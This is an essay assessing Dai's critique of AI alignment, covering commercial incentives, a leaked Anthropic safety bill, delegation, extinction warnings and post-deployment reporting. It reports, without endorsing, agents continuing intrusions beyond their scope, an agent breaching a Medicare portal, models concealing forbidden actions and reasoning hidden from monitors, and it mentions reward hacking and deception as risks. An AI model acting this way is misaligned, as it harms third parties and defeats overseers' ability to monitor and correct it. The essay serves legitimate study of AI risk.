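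These results support Dai's claim that what companies call alignment is hard to distinguish from making a better product, but they provide much less evidence about why. Ren and colleagues name three sources of safetywashing: corporate public relations, researchers who present their work as safety research to appeal to grantmakers, and a habit of treating anything by a famous safety researcher as safety research. Only the first is commercial. They even include a version of Dai's complaint, that alignment has become "business alignment" with people's preferences about tasks such as copy editing, but they class it among "dubious intuitive arguments" that only measurement can settle.

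A high correlation also doesn't make a test worthless. If a model stops repeating falsehoods because it knows more, that is still an improvement. The results at the bottom of the table are more worrying, because the more capable models flattered users more and knew more that could help someone build a weapon. The models are now old and the exact figures are out of date, but the pattern suggests that building better products will not improve every kind of safety.

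### One task or two

Whether making a good product and preventing a catastrophe are different tasks depends partly on what "alignment" means. In *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) trace the phrase "AI alignment" to researchers who, around 2016, were worried about advanced AI escaping human control. Academics and companies adopted it later. By the time of InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers were calling language models "not aligned with their users" because the models could be untruthful, toxic or unhelpful. The commercial sense is therefore newer, as Dai's argument would predict, though researchers outside companies also use it.

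Jha and colleagues argue that these aims can conflict. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to invent fewer facts. This benefits customers and people who would be harmed by misinformation. But someone who fears an AI takeover may object that the training makes the system more competent, and that a competent system with bad goals is harder to control. Dai claims only that the two aims are different. Jha and colleagues' argument is conceptual, and they don't estimate how often improving a product makes a catastrophe more likely.

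People inside Anthropic draw the distinction too. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a researcher who posts as evhub (2025) judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. The post, which began as a document for colleagues, supports Dai on the difference between the tasks but counts against any suggestion that the company has simply confused them. Anthropic's page for its *Alignment* team says the team works both to understand the risks of AI models and to develop the ideal persona for Claude, so if this is product development, the company is fairly open about it. Giving one team both jobs fits both readings, since the team might neglect the less profitable job or learn something from one that helps with the other.

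Interpretability is a better test, because studying the inside of a model does not obviously improve a chatbot. Dai set it aside as a different kind of work. Anthropic's funding of a long-term programme to understand neural networks fully counts against the idea that companies support only research that sells. But in December 2026 Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

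Lindsey gives safety reasons for the shorter horizon, though commercial pressure could also be expected to produce one. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss more. AI systems, including Claude, had also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team needed to find out why. Customers want to avoid such behaviour too, so the new work may serve both safety and commercial aims. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The two rivals may have made the same change because they face the same market, or because fully explaining a neural network is very hard.

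### Who writes the rules

Dai expected commercial incentives to influence the law too, though law is the obvious remedy if the public cannot rely on the companies. She accused OpenAI of lobbying for lighter regulation in a dispute over the European Union's AI Act while publicly calling for more government involvement. She made the charge in only half a sentence, and used the other half to warn that established companies that help design legislation may end up controlling the regulator.

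Dai's warning looked prescient in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

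Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill before Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) thought the draft read like business interests winning out over safety concerns. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence to check companies' models, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Stanciuc reports that Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Bullock's objection applies Dai's reasoning to the evaluators, since even honest people at an evaluation firm would need customers.

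Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft turned ideas the company had advocated for months into legislative language, and did not include everything the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, but argued that a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it is asking for, and that the terms were not good. Anthropic admitted that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

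The bill supports Dai's argument more strongly than any other evidence from 2026, because a rule that makes a model easier to block can cost its developer money, and the developer could help write this one. Still, this is not simply a case of a company resisting regulation. The draft would have created legal duties for Anthropic, its damage thresholds matched those in California's laws, and Mowshowitz judged it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He was also unsure that it would be better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law.

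## Whether extinction warnings encourage reliance on AI

The delegation argument in *The Artificiality of Alignment* conflates two claims. The first is that a catastrophe can happen only if people have already delegated to AI, and the second is that warnings about AI's power encourage them to delegate. Either claim could be true without the other. People might delegate a great deal to AI because it is cheap, without ever hearing an extinction warning. Warnings might also increase trust in AI even if a dangerous system could do its damage without anyone's trust.

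### Whether catastrophe requires delegation

Dai considers three routes to catastrophe that worry people in AI safety. In power-seeking, an AI keeps demanding more resources. In reward hacking, it seems to do what people want but takes a harmful shortcut. In deception, it placates people into believing it is working as designed. She replies that for any of these to happen, people must first choose to let algorithms settle questions of policy, business strategy or individual lives, or to give them control of resources such as utilities and computing power. Belshaw particularly admired this passage.

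This reply works well for reward hacking, because a shortcut does little damage when the task is unimportant. It works less well for deception. People who trust a deceptive AI choose to do so on false information, and telling them that the choice was theirs would not have protected them. Dai also leaves out deliberate misuse. Someone who uses AI to make a biological weapon needs the AI's help, but nobody else has to trust it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, name misuse as one of the two scenarios that dominate discussion of AI risk, along with a sudden grab for power by an AI.

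They then describe a slower catastrophe that consists almost entirely of delegation. In their view, economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. If AI could do most work better and more cheaply, workers would earn and spend less, so businesses would have less reason to produce what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could also use their growing wealth to change laws and public opinion so that they could replace more people. People might end up unable to secure basic necessities even if no AI deceived anyone or sought power.

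If this is right, Dai's conditional claim holds for at least one serious scenario, but it is not very reassuring. She writes "if we decide", as though society made a single decision. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to decide one at a time under competitive pressure, because a business that insists on close human oversight will lose to one that doesn't. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

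Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this scenario treats people as too passive. New machines have often provoked organised resistance, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. He therefore expects conflict, and different outcomes in different countries, rather than a steady growth in dependence. On his account, people keep some of the choice that Dai assumes. But he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, so resistance makes steady growth in dependence less likely but doesn't show that people would stop it.

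AI systems that gain access nobody gave them pose a different challenge. The LessWrong commenter's claim that a capable AI would need no one's consent was speculative when it was made, but by 2026 there were small examples. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents (AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answering questions) recognised that the attack was outside their intended scope but continued. One reasoned that the task was otherwise impossible and that its peers were doing the same. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026.

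These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they weaken Dai's condition. Somebody had delegated work to the agents and given them computing power, without the agreement of the organisations the agents broke into. One developer's decision to run an agent may therefore be enough to expose other people to harm, whereas Dai writes of a whole society that has learned to trust algorithms.

People are also willingly delegating tasks to AI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026), OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that compete with Meta's Muse, can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. In December 2026 OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. This is close to what Dai feared, on a household scale, and it is happening through millions of small decisions about convenience. It is a separate question whether extinction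 warnings influenced those decisions.

### Critihype and the effect of warnings

Dai calls the extinction argument "critihype", a term Lee Vinsel introduced in 2021, according to *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI regulation. VICE's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* describes Vinsel as a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. UMBAU's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype* also uses the term for the way newspapers repeated the dramatic claims in an open letter about AI's dangers.

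The clearest example in *To Be, Or Not To Be?* is emotion AI, software sold as able to detect people's feelings. A narrow rule that assumed the software works would reinforce its manufacturers' claim that it does. The rule could also speed the software's use in areas it didn't cover, such as hiring. Critics would do better here to say that the software doesn't work. Dai can't as easily say this about the new language models, which she calls useful and powerful. An accurate description of a working product's abilities may attract customers, whether it comes from a critic or anyone else.

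Dai also suggests the public could infer that if AI is powerful enough to cause such acute harm, it may also be capable enough to replace or substantially shape human decisions. This does not follow logically, because doing damage requires no judgment, but people could still think this way. A buyer who hears that a drug is strong enough to kill may suppose that it is strong enough to cure. Dai thinks the scale of the threat also shields alignment research from criticism, since any attempt to prevent extinction looks better than none, and leaves the public to trust the experts. That would encourage deference to AI companies even among people who never used their products.

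She calls the result a self-fulfilling prophecy. Jedlička gives the standard example, a bank run, in which customers who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Fear gives those customers an obvious reason to withdraw, but Dai's argument lacks a similar motive, because people who are frightened of AI have an obvious reason to avoid it. They will rely on it more only if the message about its power affects them more than the message about its danger. Jedlička expects predictions about AI to shape behaviour, but he counts warnings of existential risk among the early signs of resistance, alongside hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage training data.

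Dai does not measure which effect is larger. The first part of Dai's causal chain has some support. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) identifies talk of an apocalypse as one of four interdependent ingredients in the hype around ChatGPT, along with others such as the spectacle of technology giants competing. Even if this talk did add to the hype, that would not show that the hype led people to hand over decisions they would otherwise have kept.

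The obvious rival explanation is that people rely on AI because it is useful, and some evidence for this comes from Dai's own later research. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit, dating from December 2022 to November 2025. They found that ChatGPT had become an ordinary consumer product. Among posts asking for help, the share asking how to use it or seeking guidance fell from 61% in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025, while the share reporting that it was not working as expected rose from 17% to 32%. Predictions about AI's future abilities became much less common over the same period.

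In this forum, speculation about AI's power declined while people settled into routine use of ChatGPT. If the speculation had been driving their reliance, one might expect both to have risen together. This evidence is indirect, because users post only what they think is worth sharing, and alarming news coverage might have brought some of them to ChatGPT. Still, it fits the simpler explanation that people kept using ChatGPT because it helped them.

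### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

The closest study tests a related complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, with opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to a control group that saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

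The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, people who read them also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. In the second study, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a possible sign of distraction, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest study found no such effect. In every group in that study, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than catastrophe.

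This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction complaint, at least for a single reading of a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that other versions remain possible, because warnings might still affect research funding or what regulators focus on, whatever the public thinks. The experiments are even less informative about Dai's causal claim, because Hoes and Gilardi measured worries and didn't have anyone choose whether to let an AI do something. A direct test could show participants similar headlines and then offer them the chance to leave a real decision to an algorithm.

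### Dai's alternative

Dai wants people who fear catastrophe to learn from the researchers and activists who have spent years studying algorithms in courts and hospitals. They have asked when algorithms improve human decisions, how to measure the algorithms' influence and what "improve" means. For example, an algorithm might help clinicians in theory, but the way a hospital is organised shapes what it does in practice. Dai thinks people too readily dismiss such work as local case studies. If delegating decisions to AI could lead to catastrophe, knowing when to delegate would help prevent it.

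Researchers will not learn from studies of courts how to contain an agent that can break into computers, because the algorithms that give judges risk scores cannot do this. They can probably learn more from these studies about who should answer for an algorithm's mistakes, a question Dai took up next.

Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, contrasts two ideas of agency. On what she calls the mechanistic view, an agent represents the world, has goals and acts to achieve them, so a language model may qualify. On the volitional view, which she takes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, an agent also has purposes of its own and chooses what kind of being to become. A computer calculates a payroll only because people use it to do so. Dai thinks Anthropic's written principles do not give an AI purposes of its own, because people wrote them. She thinks neither view lets anyone hold an AI morally responsible,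 and proposes treating AI as the outcome of political processes in which people with conflicting aims decide what to build.

She uses democratic theory to explain what would make such a process legitimate. People who lose an election may dislike the result even though they agreed beforehand to majority voting. The people whose comparisons train a chatbot have not agreed to any similar procedure, yet a company turns their choices into rules for everyone.

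Dai uses the same distinction to criticise research on existential risk. She argues that researchers infer, without justification, that an AI's growing ability, which is mechanistic, will lead to desires of its own, which are volitional. This is her most philosophical objection to the extinction argument, and probably not her strongest. An AI that needs more computing power to finish a task has a reason to acquire it, whether or not it has purposes in Taylor's sense. The agents in Großmann's example carried on with an attack because their task seemed impossible otherwise. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe also doesn't require an AI to want anything. These objections don't undermine Dai's point about responsibility. Großmann, starting from different premises, also concludes that people who deploy agents should remain accountable for what the agents do.

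In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) turn this concern for accountability into a practical proposal, first made in 2025 and revised in June 2026. People affected by an AI system would report bad experiences with it, and an organisation would combine the reports, look for patterns and act on any that were serious enough. One model for this is the American reporting system for vaccine side effects, whose records helped researchers establish that the heart inflammation some doctors had noticed after COVID-19 vaccination was limited to younger men.

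Their example from AI is a medical scribe, a product that writes up doctors' appointments. A hospital system collects clinicians' notes about the scribe's mistakes, along with the scribe's text and the clinicians' edits. A single corrected prescription identifies one error, but many similar corrections might show that the scribe tends to go wrong when patients must take a medicine on a schedule. The hospital can then warn its staff and tell the company that makes the product. So far the researchers have only grouped past reports and have not done the continuous monitoring they recommend. Their preliminary finding is that certain types of error may affect patient safety.

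Dai and colleagues call this a step towards democratic AI, because citizens in a democracy can object to what a government does after it takes office. They acknowledge that people may submit biased reports or none at all, and that developers may ignore the results. Reports also arrive after harm has begun, so they can help with damage that builds up slowly but not with a single catastrophe such as the extinction discussed in Dai's original essay.

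The Reddit study shows what early detection might look like. Dai and colleagues found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or feeling attached to it began rising almost immediately after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. They then applied a monitoring method to the old posts in chronological order. The method identifies recurring topics, compares each topic's frequency with its past level and raises an alert when the increase is too large to attribute to chance. It would have flagged the growing emotional use by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem and half a year before the company withdrew its sycophantic update.

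Reddit's users are younger, whiter and more often male than the general public, and the researchers do not claim to have proved that GPT-4o caused the rise. But the reliance this trend reflects mattered a great deal to the people involved. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30.5% of the complaints about it in the following week involved emotional attachment or support, though such conversations made up less than 2% of ChatGPT use. This reliance seems to have grown because people found the product warm and patient, and extinction warnings seem unlikely to have added much to it.

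### Between AI ethics and AI safety

Much of this work belongs to the tradition of AI ethics. Dai starts with harm to particular people and trusts them to know things about a system that its designers do not. Unlike many critics in that tradition, she treats preventing extinction as a reasonable goal.

In *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, which Reboot published in April 2025, Wang and Göksel define censorship as the intentional suppression of content by states and corporations, and conclude that all alignment is censorship. They worry, for example, that a government could press companies to make chatbots refuse questions about abortion. Their concern is how much control alignment training gives to companies and states, whereas Dai fears that it changes too little. They call the endless debate about existential risk a distraction from the power that companies already have. On that view, Dai concedes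 too much when she judges alignment by whether it could prevent extinction.

Someone in AI safety could make nearly the opposite objection. If competition forces companies to delegate to AI, or if one developer's agent can endanger everyone, then careful studies of hospitals will not be enough, and the public needs to hear about the danger. Dai's claim that such warnings encourage reliance on AI makes it harder to warn people, because it casts suspicion on the warnings themselves. Without evidence that warnings have this effect, the claim is a weak reason for people who sincerely expect a catastrophe to keep quiet.

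The two communities have also become harder to tell apart. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mainly peer-reviewed research on AI safety and found a wide range of concerns, including bias, poor monitoring and systems that fail under unfamiliar conditions. They argue that the findings challenge the habit of associating safety mainly with existential risk, though they do not want to diminish that risk. Their method probably makes the field look somewhat broader than it is. Dai noted in 2023 that people worried about extinction first published many of their ideas as long forum posts, which a review of journals and conferences would largely miss.

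Some researchers now connect the two sets of concerns directly. Jedlička describes a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights gradually weaken society until it collapses. Critics of present-day AI have studied these harms for years, and in this scenario they also lead to an existential catastrophe. This is close to Dai's view that people who fear extinction can learn from local cases. The disagreement over priorities remains, however. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observes that scepticism about existential risk receives plenty of press coverage but scholars have rarely developed it systematically. Dai's essay has the same limitation. It states the causal claim about warnings forcefully, but her later papers pursue accountability instead of testing it.
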